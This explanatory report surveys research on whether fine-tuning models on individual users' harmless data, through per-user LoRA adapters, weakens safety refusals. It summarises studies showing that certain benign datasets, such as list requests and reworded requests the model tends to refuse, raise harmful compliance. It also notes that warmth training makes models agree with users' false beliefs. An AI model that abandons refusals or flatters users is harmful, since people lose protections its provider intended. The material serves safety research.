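# Loss of refusals in AI models trained on individual users

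## What are refusals, adapters and reward models?

Companies that offer AI chat assistants train them to turn down certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do something its provider does not want it to do. The provider is the organization that supplies the model and usually runs the service. Researchers have found ways to fit a language model to one person, either by training it further on that person's data or by rewarding it for replies that person likes. Both methods change the model itself, and either can weaken its refusals even when nobody wants that.

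Suppose a woman lets her assistant train on a year of her emails, recipes and minutes from an allotment society. Nothing in them is harmful or related to spying on people. The assistant now drafts letters that sound like her, but it also explains, when someone asks, how to read another person's text messages without their knowledge. It refused to do this a month earlier, and she never asked for the change. *Personalization Meets Safety* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists this risk first among the risks of adapting models to users, but the evidence it cites comes from training on narrow tasks, not on people's private letters.

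### Where refusals come from

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of it, and developers then train it to refuse harmful requests. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) lists three common methods. Developers can train the model to imitate safe replies to harmful requests. They can give it pairs of replies, one harmful and one harmless, and train it to favour the harmless one. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

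*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains its reasoning models to follow a safety policy. Engineers attach the written policy to a request and have a model consult it before answering. Another model filters out unsafe answers. The engineers then remove the policy from the request and train on the request, the reasoning and the answer, followed by reinforcement learning. By the end, the model can follow the policy without being shown it, because training has encoded it in the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anything that later changes the weights can therefore change how the model follows the policy.

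Refusal examples can be a small part of the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the mix for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Of the roughly 2.1 million examples in the imitation stage, 10,957 come from the safety dataset CoCoNot. On SORRY-Bench, a standard set of unsafe requests, the share of unsafe answers from one version of Olmo 3 still fell from 39.0% before the imitation stage to 3.9% at the end of training, according to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026). The share was 3.0% after the imitation stage, rose during training on preference pairs, and fell part of the way back during reinforcement learning.

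A model can also over-refuse, which means declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. A drop in over-refusal after further training is an improvement. Refusal loss is a drop, after further training, in how often a model refuses requests that its provider wants it to refuse. The total count of refusals falls in both cases, so careful tests measure the two separately. The XSTest collection has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the share of the 250 safe prompts that the model declines.

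A model that refuses more harmful requests can also refuse more harmless ones. On cyber-related coding tests, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. For Opus 4.5, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* cites a figure of 99.78% on harmful requests and a refusal rate of 0.23% on benign ones, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. If a personal model answers more requests than it used to, it may only have stopped refusing harmless ones.

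Some requests fall between the two. Yuan and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's o3, which fully answered a request for the wiring needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge when it was worded in dry technical terms, but refused when the same request opened by asking how to light the charge at a distance. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to what Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions, in which the model may give general guidance but withhold the dangerous specifics. Such a reply is neither a plain refusal nor harmful compliance, which makes counting harder.

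### Fine-tuning and the low-rank adapter

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. The software checks how probable the model made each word in the new text, given the words before it, and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it produces a second model as large as the first. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, each copy takes up 350 gigabytes.

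Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed something much cheaper, the low-rank adapter. (LoRA is short for low-rank adaptation.) A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. The method freezes a matrix W, places two thin matrices B and A beside it, and trains only those:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W. B starts as all zeros, so before the first training step the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. In practice, the update added to W is BA times a constant, α/r.

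The rank, r, is the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the matrix. At rank 1, the adapter adds one pattern to the output in proportion to how strongly one pattern appears in its input. At rank 8, it has eight such pairs of input and output patterns.

A rank-r adapter for a d by k matrix needs r × (d + k) weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the same count, with 4,096 as a typical matrix dimension and 8 as the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 adapter for it holds 8 × 8,192 = 65,536, or 0.39% as many, and a rank-1 adapter holds 8,192. These counts measure how much there is to train and store, but they are a poor guide to how far behaviour can shift, because the product BA still acts on every input to the matrix.

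The savings are large. Adapting only some of GPT-3's matrices at rank 4, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new variant from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred variants then take about 354 gigabytes, since they share one copy of the big model, where a hundred full copies would take 35 terabytes. A server can also swap one adapter for another while it runs. At that price it becomes thinkable to give every user an adapter, as in OPPU, a method that *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) examines. The shared, safety-trained model is then the base model, and the base model plus one user's adapter is a personal model. (Some papers use "base" for a model before any safety training, as the one on Olmo 3 does.)

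Safety training is expensive and happens once, on the base model. The provider doesn't repeat it after fitting an adapter to a customer's data. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) point out in *SafeTuneBed* that the provider is therefore implicitly assuming the refusals will survive. Experiments with benign data, which contains no harmful requests or answers, give reason to doubt this.

One common kind of personalization doesn't change the model's weights. An assistant can keep notes on its user and add them, or even a year of the user's emails, to the prompt, which is the text the model receives with each request. Luo and colleagues write the reply as y = LLM(x, U, M), where x is the request, U a compact description of the user and M the stored memory of past conversations. All the personal information is in the inputs, and the function LLM is the same for every user. The prompt can still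 affect replies, including refusals, but clearing it restores the base model, and the provider has only one set of weights to test. Adapters change the function itself, so if each user has an adapter, there are as many functions as users.

### Reward models

Fine-tuning on text teaches a model to imitate. Reinforcement learning needs scores, and these often come from a reward model, a model trained on people's choices to score replies. To build one, a developer shows people two replies to the same request and records which they prefer. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

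P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_a − s_b)))

Here s_a and s_b are the scores of the two replies, and each reply's chance of being chosen depends only on the difference between them. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance. A reply that scores one point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

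Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the formula's result, so the formula sets no level below which a reply is unacceptable. A refusal scores well only if the people choosing between replies tended to prefer it to the alternative. If they mostly picked the reply that helped, the refusal scores lower, even when the request was dangerous. Who does the choosing therefore matters a good deal. A pooled reward model fits its scores to the choices of many people, while a per-user reward model fits them to one person's.

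Developers can score safety separately instead of leaving refusals to preference. In OpenAI's safe-completion training, each reply gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, where s measures how well the reply follows the written policy. The reward is h × s. A reply that clearly breaks the policy has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives can still get a moderate reward. The Bradley-Terry formula has no equivalent of s, so a developer who wants one has to add it.

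### Counting refusals

To measure refusal loss, researchers give the same set of harmful requests to the base model and to the model after further training, then compare the results. The usual measure is the harmful compliance rate, the share of these requests that a model fulfils, which many papers call the attack success rate. For example, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench, ten from each of 44 risk categories, and counted the replies that gave substantial help.

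Deciding what counts as help is the hard part. The method that needs the least computation is to search each reply for stock refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a judge with a list of 30 keywords. It counts a reply as a successful attack if the reply contains none of them, has at least ten characters and is not an error or block message. Hossain and colleagues likewise count any reply without a refusal keyword as a success. This method always gives the same answer for the same reply, but it errs in both directions. It could count "I can't promise this is legal, but here is how" as a refusal and a polite change of subject as compliance.

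Personal models seem especially prone to that last error. A model trained on someone's emails may well decline the way that person would ("nah, leave it"). A search for phrases that ordinary assistants use would miss such refusals, and the model would wrongly appear to have lost them.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared phrase matching with human ratings of 1,361 replies, most of them to jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get round a model's refusals. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated the harm by 0.484 on average, because a reply can avoid refusing and still contain nothing usable. The paper's own scorer, which gives 0 to any refusal and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the reply is, overstated it by 0.012 on average. Because the 0.484 was measured mostly on jailbreaks, it would be a mistake to subtract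 it from results for fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuned models do produce empty replies, however. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions and found that some answered harmful requests with a single letter. Phrase matching can't handle such replies well. Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to flag unsafe text, also handled them poorly and marked many as unsafe.

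Llama Guard is one of many judge models, which are language models that read a request and a reply and return a verdict. They are mostly better than phrase lists, but their verdicts differ. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets. On the harder dataset, which left out plain refusals, about a third of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge classified as successful attacks were failures according to the human labels. The best judge, JADES, wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed attacks in that dataset. JADES's developers also made the other dataset, which could have favored it there, but it ranked first on both.

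Some judges also look for refusal while others look for harm, and as *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) notes, a reply that does not refuse does not necessarily comply. For the smallest model that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained, the harm score often fell during training while the compliance score rose. Results also depend on which requests are used. After training on school mathematics, their 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a different set of harmful requests.

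Compliance scores can also differ by chance. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama model several times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one run scored 0.73 for compliance and another scored 0.82. If two personal models, each trained and tested once, differ by a few points, the difference could be due to chance alone.

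## How is a model trained for one person, and who does it?

The most direct way to build a personal model is to train a separate adapter on each user's history. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method as OPPU, short for One PEFT Per User. PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is a family of training methods that use relatively few computing resources, including LoRA. Later methods are mostly attempts to reduce the resources OPPU needs or to make it work for people with little data.

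### One adapter per user

OPPU starts from a list of things the user did before a certain date. Most items are pairs: a film description and the tag the user gave it, a product review and its star rating, or an article and the headline the user wrote for it. Some histories are plain text, such as old tweets, and the adapter learns to predict the next word in them.

Tan and colleagues first fine-tune the shared model on other people's data, so that it learns how to tag a film or write a headline. They merge that training into the model's weights and freeze them. Then they attach a new rank-8 adapter for one user and train only the adapter, making two or three passes through that user's history. The training signal is how well the model predicts what the user wrote or chose, and it contains nothing about refusals.

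Training produces a small file for each person. OPPU adapts two matrices in each of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, the model used in the experiments, and each matrix is 4,096 by 4,096. Adapting these 64 matrices means training about 4.2 million weights, which take up roughly 8 megabytes at two bytes each, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the whole model. Training 100 of these adapters one after another took between 12 minutes and 12 hours on a server with three graphics processors (GPUs), or roughly seven seconds to seven minutes per person.

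When a request arrives, the system loads the user's adapter and generates a reply as usual, adding the adapter's output to that of the frozen matrices. It no longer needs the user's history, although some versions of OPPU still put relevant items from it in the prompt.

Tan and colleagues tested OPPU on LaMP, a public benchmark for personalization, using the 100 users with the longest histories for each of seven tasks. The gains varied by task. With no history in the prompt, the adapter raised accuracy at predicting a user's film tags from 47.8% to 60.0%. The usual score for headlines is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the model's text shares with what the person wrote. The adapter raised it only from 0.186 to 0.191.

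### Generated and shared adapters

Seven minutes of GPU time per user adds up to a great deal for a hundred million users, particularly if their adapters need regular updates. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to avoid training for each user in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. Their method, Profile-to-PEFT, uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network.

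The shared model first writes a summary of the user's history. The system adds a few past items that resemble the current request, and a separate model turns this profile into a list of numbers. For each place in the model that needs adapting, the hypernetwork takes those numbers and a code for that place, and outputs the matrices A and B.

To train the hypernetwork, Tan and colleagues generate an adapter from a user's earlier history, attach it to the model, and measure how well the model predicts what the user did next. They adjust the hypernetwork to reduce the error, repeating this across many users. After about seven and a half hours of training, the hypernetwork can produce an adapter for a new user in 0.57 seconds, compared with 20.44 seconds for OPPU. The adapters depend on the person. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the profiles, average classification accuracy on their harder set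 of test users fell from 58.1% to 53.5%, about what the model scored with no personalization.

A user's adapter can differ from one request to the next, because the profile can include items chosen to fit the current request. A provider that tested one of these adapters for safety would not have tested the others.

*MTA* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), short for Merge-then-Adapt, is designed for users with short histories. It sorts users into clusters by the content of their histories and trains an ordinary adapter for the most active user in each cluster. For a new user, the system finds the two most similar of these "anchor" users and averages their adapters, giving more weight to the closer match. It can use the merged adapter as is, storing nothing permanent for the new user, or freeze it and train a very small adapter, of rank 4 for example, on the few examples the new user has.

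Li and colleagues report that MTA did better than OPPU on all five tasks they tried with LaMP users who had little history. The average error in predicting star ratings fell from 0.243 to 0.198 of a star, and the ROUGE-1 score for headlines rose from 0.214 to 0.240. MTA correctly guessed which of two papers a researcher would cite 54.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The benchmarks reported for OPPU, Profile-to-PEFT and MTA measure whether the model picks the label or writes the sentence that the user would have, and none of them tests refusals. OPPU's model might have had few refusals to lose, since Tan and colleagues name Llama-2-7B as their model and Meta released the safety-trained version separately, as Llama-2-7B-chat. The other two methods started from instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which do refuse some requests. Running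 a few hundred harmful prompts before and after training would have taken little compute.

MTA also makes refusal loss harder to trace. A new user's model contains weights trained on two other users' data. If an anchor user's adapter weakened refusals, the models of everyone matched with that anchor could also refuse somewhat less, and searching the new user's own data would not reveal the cause.

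### How one server handles thousands of adapters

Personal models share one copy of the base model and can share most of the computation. For an input x, an adapted matrix outputs Wx + BAx. The large part, Wx, uses the same weights for everyone, so a server can compute it for many users' requests together. It then computes the small part, BAx, with each user's own A and B, and adds the two.

*S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system for serving many adapters that share one model. The system manages memory in a common pool, processes requests for different adapters in the same batch and uses custom GPU code. The paper reports that a single machine can serve thousands of adapters this way. At the size OPPU uses, a thousand adapters take up about 8.4 gigabytes, less than the model they share, and a million take up about 8.4 terabytes.

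In MTA, Li and colleagues merge the averaged adapter into the model's weights before they train the small personal adapter, which would give every user a separate full model. Because the averaged adapter is only added to the original weights, W, a server could store it separately and get the same output.

*MinT* (2026) describes a system that handles both training and serving. It keeps the shared model loaded, exports each newly trained adapter as a "revision", checks that the revision fits the loaded model and places it alongside. If an update goes wrong, the provider can go back to an earlier revision. Test results apply only to the revision that was tested, so each update to a user's adapter leaves the provider with an untested model.

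### The case for weights and the case for text

Mind Lab, the group behind MinT, wants to see millions of personal models. *On the Scaling of PEFT* (2026) sets out its argument in three steps. A stronger shared model makes a small adapter more useful, because the adapter only has to redirect abilities the model already has. Adapters can be small enough to train and store cheaply. Once they are cheap, every person can have one that persists and keeps learning. Mind Lab has an interest in this conclusion, since it builds the infrastructure.

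Mind Lab acknowledges that an adapter does not store everything about a person or replace retrieval, which means looking up saved text and adding it to the prompt. It would keep facts and documents as text, leave calendars and files in their own applications, and use the adapter for habits, skills and ways of acting.

One reason is that an adapter can store only a limited amount of text. In 263 runs, Mind Lab had adapters memorize simple records and then questioned the models about them. Recall was nearly perfect up to about one token (a word or piece of a word) per thousand trained weights, and it collapsed beyond about one per hundred. By that measure, an OPPU adapter could hold roughly 4,000 tokens reliably and would fail somewhere before 42,000. The LaMP users who rated products had histories averaging about 200,000 tokens. The capacity estimate is rough because it comes from artificial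 records and different models, but an adapter of this size clearly can't hold a year of someone's emails word for word, and it picks up tendencies instead.

Very small adapters also give less consistent results. Mind Lab used reinforcement learning to train adapters of nine ranks on mathematics, with six random seeds for each setting. The best runs at ranks 1 to 4 came close to the best at ranks 16 and 32, but the smaller adapters had lower averages and their results varied more. If this is also true of training on personal data, two people with similar histories could end up with rather different models.

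Mind Lab wants the adapter to help decide when to avoid an action and "which behaviors are natural or unacceptable for a particular user". This is close to refusing, though a provider's refusals concern behaviours that are unacceptable for any user. Both would be in the same weights, and nothing in the design described above separates them.

In *Guardian Angels* (2025), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposes models that emulate one user's personality, values and preferences, and argues that prompting a model with frozen weights won't be enough to make them useful. Gwern labels the proposal only "possible". A model that successfully copied one person's values would presumably refuse what that person refuses, which may be much less than the provider wants it to refuse.

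The opposing view is that stored text already gives most of the benefit. The best evidence for it comes from experiments by people who favour adapters. These average scores come from Profile-to-PEFT's tests on randomly chosen users. Like ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L measures overlap with the person's own writing, but it counts words that appear in the same order.

| Method | Label accuracy | Writing (ROUGE-L) | Time per request |
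|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 50.5% | 0.207 | 32 ms |
| Two past items in the prompt | 50.7% | 0.216 | 45 ms |
| Full history in the prompt | 57.5% | 0.224 | 462 ms |
| OPPU adapter | 56.8% | 0.221 | 36 ms |
| Profile-to-PEFT adapter | 58.0% | 0.244 | 40 ms |

For choosing labels, putting the user's full history in the prompt improved the score by 7.0 points, compared with 7.5 for the best adapter. For writing, it gave less than half the adapter's improvement. That advantage disappeared when Tan and colleagues picked test users who were unlike those the hypernetwork had trained on. For these users, the full history scored 0.246 and the generated adapter 0.243. The adapter's clearest advantage is speed, since a long history in the prompt makes every request more than ten times slower.

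OPPU's results support the same conclusion. On five of the seven tasks, the best text-only method beat the adapter used without any text. Combining the two did best on all seven, though sometimes only slightly. The adapter was especially useful when the history contained nothing similar to the request. With only dissimilar items available, retrieval scored 62.6% on the citation task, worse than no personalization (65.9%), while the adapter scored 68.3%.

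MTA's error on star ratings was half that of the best retrieval method, which looks like stronger evidence for personalizing a model through its weights. But the text methods in that comparison used at most five of a person's past items. Li and colleagues did not compare MTA with a prompt containing the full history, which was the strongest text method for labels in Profile-to-PEFT's tests.

*On the Scaling of PEFT* includes a comparison that bears more directly on refusals, although none of its tests measured them. On a small Qwen model, writing memories into an ordinary adapter raised the score on questions about long conversations from 40.8 to 48.1. It also lowered the score for following instructions from 81.9 to 76.7 and the score on difficult science questions from 39.4 to 29.3. Averaged over all the tests, the model scored 46.8 with no memory, 44.9 with the adapter, and 44.6 with text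 retrieval, though clearing the prompt undoes the loss from retrieval. These results show that training a model to remember can damage abilities unrelated to the memories.

On this evidence, text memory seems to provide most of the benefit when the task is to predict a user's choices. The main reasons to train weights for each user are speed, style and requests unlike anything in the user's history. However, all of these comparisons used models with 4 to 8 billion weights. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that learning from examples in the prompt works well in larger models but lags behind fine-tuning in models of about 2 to 10 billion weights. If that is right, personal adapters would help the small models that run on phones more than they would help the largest assistants.

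### Who offers it

Most of the public work is research. OPPU, Profile-to-PEFT and MTA are university projects, the first two with Amazon co-authors, and all three report tests on public datasets. Augenstein and colleagues at Google have designed a hypernetwork that runs on a phone and generates an adapter for the phone's owner, because ordinary fine-tuning needs far more memory than a phone has. They also tested their method on public datasets, and they don't announce a product. Some of the groundwork for such a product exists, since Android's system for running language models on phones already accepts LoRA adapters.

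Fine-tuning services are tools for developers rather than personal assistants. Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, lets developers train adapters on models that the company hosts, and MinT's interface follows Tinker's design. In *MinT*, an adapter may represent a product branch, an experimental version or a variant for one "tenant", meaning one customer of the service. That customer could be a company with thousands of users who all share a single adapter. Nothing technical prevents a developer from training a separate adapter for each user.

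There is much less evidence about consumer products, and none of this work establishes whether any large consumer assistant trains separate weights for each user. *On the Scaling of PEFT* calls a world of millions of personal models a "broader ambition", and in mid-2026 Gwern was still arguing that they should be built.

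## Does training on one person's harmless data weaken refusals?

Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The size of the loss depends on the model, the data and the settings. In published results, it ranges from almost no change to the model fulfilling more than half of the harmful requests it used to refuse. Nearly all the evidence comes from public datasets written by many people or by other language models. Nobody appears to have published a refusal test on an adapter trained on a real person's data.

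### The original finding

The best-known demonstration is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They further trained two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on datasets that developers commonly use to make models more helpful. Alpaca contains about 52,000 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model. Dolly contains about 15,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. LLaVA-Instruct consists of instructions about images, and they used it only for Llama. They trained each model for a single pass through the data.

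Qi and colleagues then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply for harm from 1 to 5. The harmful compliance rates below count only replies that scored 5, not those that helped a little.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
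| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The same model starts at slightly different rates because each dataset has its own standard instructions to the model, which Qi and colleagues used in both training and testing.

Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, in both models and with every dataset. The models generally became more harmful when Qi and colleagues made the weights change faster or updated them after smaller batches of examples. Extra passes through the data did not reliably make the models more harmful.

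These losses are much smaller than those from openly harmful data, where 100 examples took both models to 80% or more. But most customers have harmless data, and they have no particular reason to test a model's refusals after training on it. However, both models are old, and the main results for Llama come from changing all the weights instead of training an adapter.

### Newer tests disagree

Fraser and colleagues repeated the experiment with adapters in 2025. They used versions of Alpaca and Dolly without safety-related questions, cut to 14,624 examples each, to train a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion. They trained each model on each dataset five times with different random seeds, making five passes through the data each time. In every combination, the trained model fulfilled substantially more of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench than it had before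 training. The rate then stayed level or kept rising with further passes. The result is a little weaker because the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the versions released before that training, so it isn't clear how often the models refused harmful requests to begin with.

The most useful part of the study is a control. Fraser and colleagues had the small Llama answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself, and then trained it on its own answers. The questions and the training method stayed the same. The model ended up far less harmful than the one trained on the original answers, and after one pass through its own Dolly answers it was slightly safer than at the start, although that gain disappeared with more passes. Training an adapter is therefore not enough to cause a large loss. The text has to differ from what the model would have written anyway. (A model that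 trains on its own answers also has little to correct, so its weights probably move less.)

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested a wider range of conditions in 2026 and got much less uniform results. They trained four models with between 1 and 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets: Alpaca, school mathematics, multiple-choice science questions, longer science problems, and reading comprehension with yes-or-no answers. For each model and dataset, they used four adapter settings, combining a rank of 16 or 64 with adapters on either a few of the model's matrices or nearly all of them. This made 80 training runs, each with five passes through the data. They then gave the models 1,840 harmful requests from four collections and used Llama Guard to judge the replies.

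Harm generally rose during the first one or two training passes and fell later. By the last pass, the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as before training, and a Qwen model with 4 billion weights was safer. Only the 1-billion-weight Llama was more harmful on average. The final versions were usually the most accurate at the task, so a developer would probably keep them. But a lower harm score doesn't prove that refusals came back, because some of these models had become incoherent.

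The strongest evidence that training on harmless data does not weaken refusals comes from *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), although the paper's main purpose was to find harmless data that does weaken them. Wang and colleagues trained two Llama models and a Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. They then tested the models on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and a judge model scored the replies from 1, a clear refusal, to 5. The averages after training were 1.04, 1.13 and 1.00. At an average of 1.13, at most about 3% of replies can have scored 5, compared with the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues found for Llama-2 after training on Alpaca. Averages on two other collections of harmful requests were higher, between 1.08 and 1.69, which Wang and colleagues describe as close to the models' behavior before training.

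The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 examples, Fraser and colleagues used nearly 15,000, and Qi and colleagues used even more for Alpaca. The model seems to matter too. The 1-billion-weight Llama became more harmful in both studies that used it, while larger and newer models often did not. If small models are more fragile, that is a problem for personalization, because personal adapters seem to offer the most on small models that run on phones. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the Mistral model that lost refusals in Fraser and colleagues' tests is about as large as the models that recovered in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests.

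Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found the same inconsistency while testing a way to repair adapters. In *CSULoRA*, they accept that harmless training can degrade safety but call the effect "inconsistent across datasets and hyperparameters" (training settings). To produce a loss of refusals reliably, they mixed 1,000 unsafe examples into 19,000 harmless ones. Training on this mixture raised a small Llama model's harmful compliance rate from 2.7% to 60.6%.

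The remark comes without figures, but it should lower confidence in the size of the effect. Researchers who study how to restore refusals need models whose refusals have weakened. If they leave out the settings in which refusals held up, the published losses will overstate what usually happens.

### Which harmless data does the damage?

He et al. (2024) searched the Alpaca and Dolly datasets for the harmless examples that most weaken refusals. They used the model's internal representation of the text to compare each harmless example with a set of harmful ones, and selected the closest matches. According to a summary by Fraser et al., the most damaging examples tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematics.

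*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* compares He and colleagues' selection method with a simpler one. Llama-2-7b-Chat scored 0% for harm before training and 40.7% after training on the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' method ranked worst. The simpler method sorts Alpaca into 20 groups of similar examples, without using any harmful examples, and picks 100 at random from a group of list requests. Training on those gave 56.3%. For Dolly, the figures were 52.3% and 68.7%. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 75%, so 100 harmless requests of one kind raised the harm score nearly as much.

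The paper's explanation is that when all the examples are alike, the model fits itself closely to that one kind of text and loses some of its earlier training. If so, personal models would be at greater risk, since one person's data is more uniform than a public dataset. But the Alpaca group consisted of list requests, so the comparison can't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of lists.

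The effect also looks much weaker on newer models. Wang and colleagues trained their three models on He and colleagues' 100 worst Alpaca examples and got average AdvBench scores of 1.20, 1.59 and 1.04. Even at 1.59, no more than 15% of replies can have scored 5. The evidence on mathematics has weakened too. Lyu and colleagues, whom Fraser and colleagues cite, found that training on school mathematics compromised the safety of Llama-2-7b-Chat, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues got mixed results when they trained a newer Llama on the same kind of problems.

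#### Data that resembles the safety training

Refusals may also depend on how closely the new data resembles the data that taught the model to refuse. Companies rarely publish that data, so *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* builds its own safety-trained models. It starts with a Llama-2 model that has had no safety training and trains it on ordinary conversations mixed with refusals of harmful requests. One version gets the safety examples most similar to the later training data, and another gets the least similar. After the same later training, the models with similar safety data complied with harmful requests up to 10.33 percentage points more often. That is the maximum over several kinds of later training, including some on openly harmful data, so the usual difference for harmless data is probably smaller.

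Wang and colleagues' main experiment used harmless requests that a model tends to refuse. They reworded ordinary Alpaca requests to make the model more likely to refuse them, then trained it on the reworded requests paired with the original harmless answers. Llama Guard flagged none of the examples as harmful. Average AdvBench scores rose to 2.56, 2.82 and 2.08, compared with about 1 after ordinary Alpaca training.

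They think the model learns to answer where it would have refused, and that this habit carries over from harmless requests to harmful ones. The habit carried over only when the model was strongly inclined to refuse the training requests and those requests didn't share a superficial feature that it could learn to ignore instead. The model still refused ordinary requests about as often as before (3.5% compared with 3.0%), so it had not simply collapsed.

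The kind of data therefore mattered more than whether it was harmful. Most of the increase in harmful compliance came when more than 70% of the examples were of this kind. When only 10% were, the harmful compliance rate was 11%, as measured by a phrase search, which tends to overcount.

These results suggest that some users' models would lose more refusals than others. A nurse's notes mention overdoses, a crime novelist's drafts mention poison, and a locksmith's emails explain how to open doors. These texts are harmless, but they resemble the requests that a model learns to refuse, and an adapter trained on them would learn to write about those subjects. A model trained on emails about an allotment society might lose far fewer refusals. Nobody has tested this on real users, and few people's data would consist mostly of text that a model is inclined to refuse.

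#### Warmth and agreeableness

Many people would probably like their assistant to be warmer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote 3,667 replies from real conversations with AI systems in a warmer tone, keeping the content, and trained five models on them. Four were open models with between 8 and 70 billion weights, which they trained with adapters, and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, but they refused the harmful requests in AdvBench about as often as the originals.

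This is some of the best counter-evidence because it includes larger models than most of the other studies and a kind of change users might want. It fits Fraser and colleagues' control, since the training text was an AI system's replies with the tone altered. It also shows that refusals can survive while other parts of a model's behaviour get worse.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, got a less reassuring result. They trained four models on several collections of emotional conversation, each with 1,431 examples, and tested them on 300 harmful requests. The table omits the fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, because it complied with 94.3% of the requests before training and so had few refusals to lose.

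| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 59.7% | 36.7% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75.0% | 88.3% | 59.0% |
| Lahnala-style empathy data | 78.0% | 83.7% | 79.3% |
| ESConv (emotional support) | 55.3% | 44.3% | 41.0% |
| Conversations with disagreeable users | 36.0% | 43.3% | 34.3% |

People who score low on agreeableness, a personality trait, tend to be sceptical and blunt. Training on conversations with such users left all of the models at least slightly safer than before, while most of the other empathetic data made them less safe. Cheung and Yang then rewrote one set of conversations in several ways. Making the AI system's replies warmer, as Ibrahim and colleagues had done, raised the harmful compliance rate in two of the four models. Making only the users' messages blunter restored much of the safety but lost the warmth. When they also rewrote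 the replies to be warm and calming, all four models became warmer and safer than before training.

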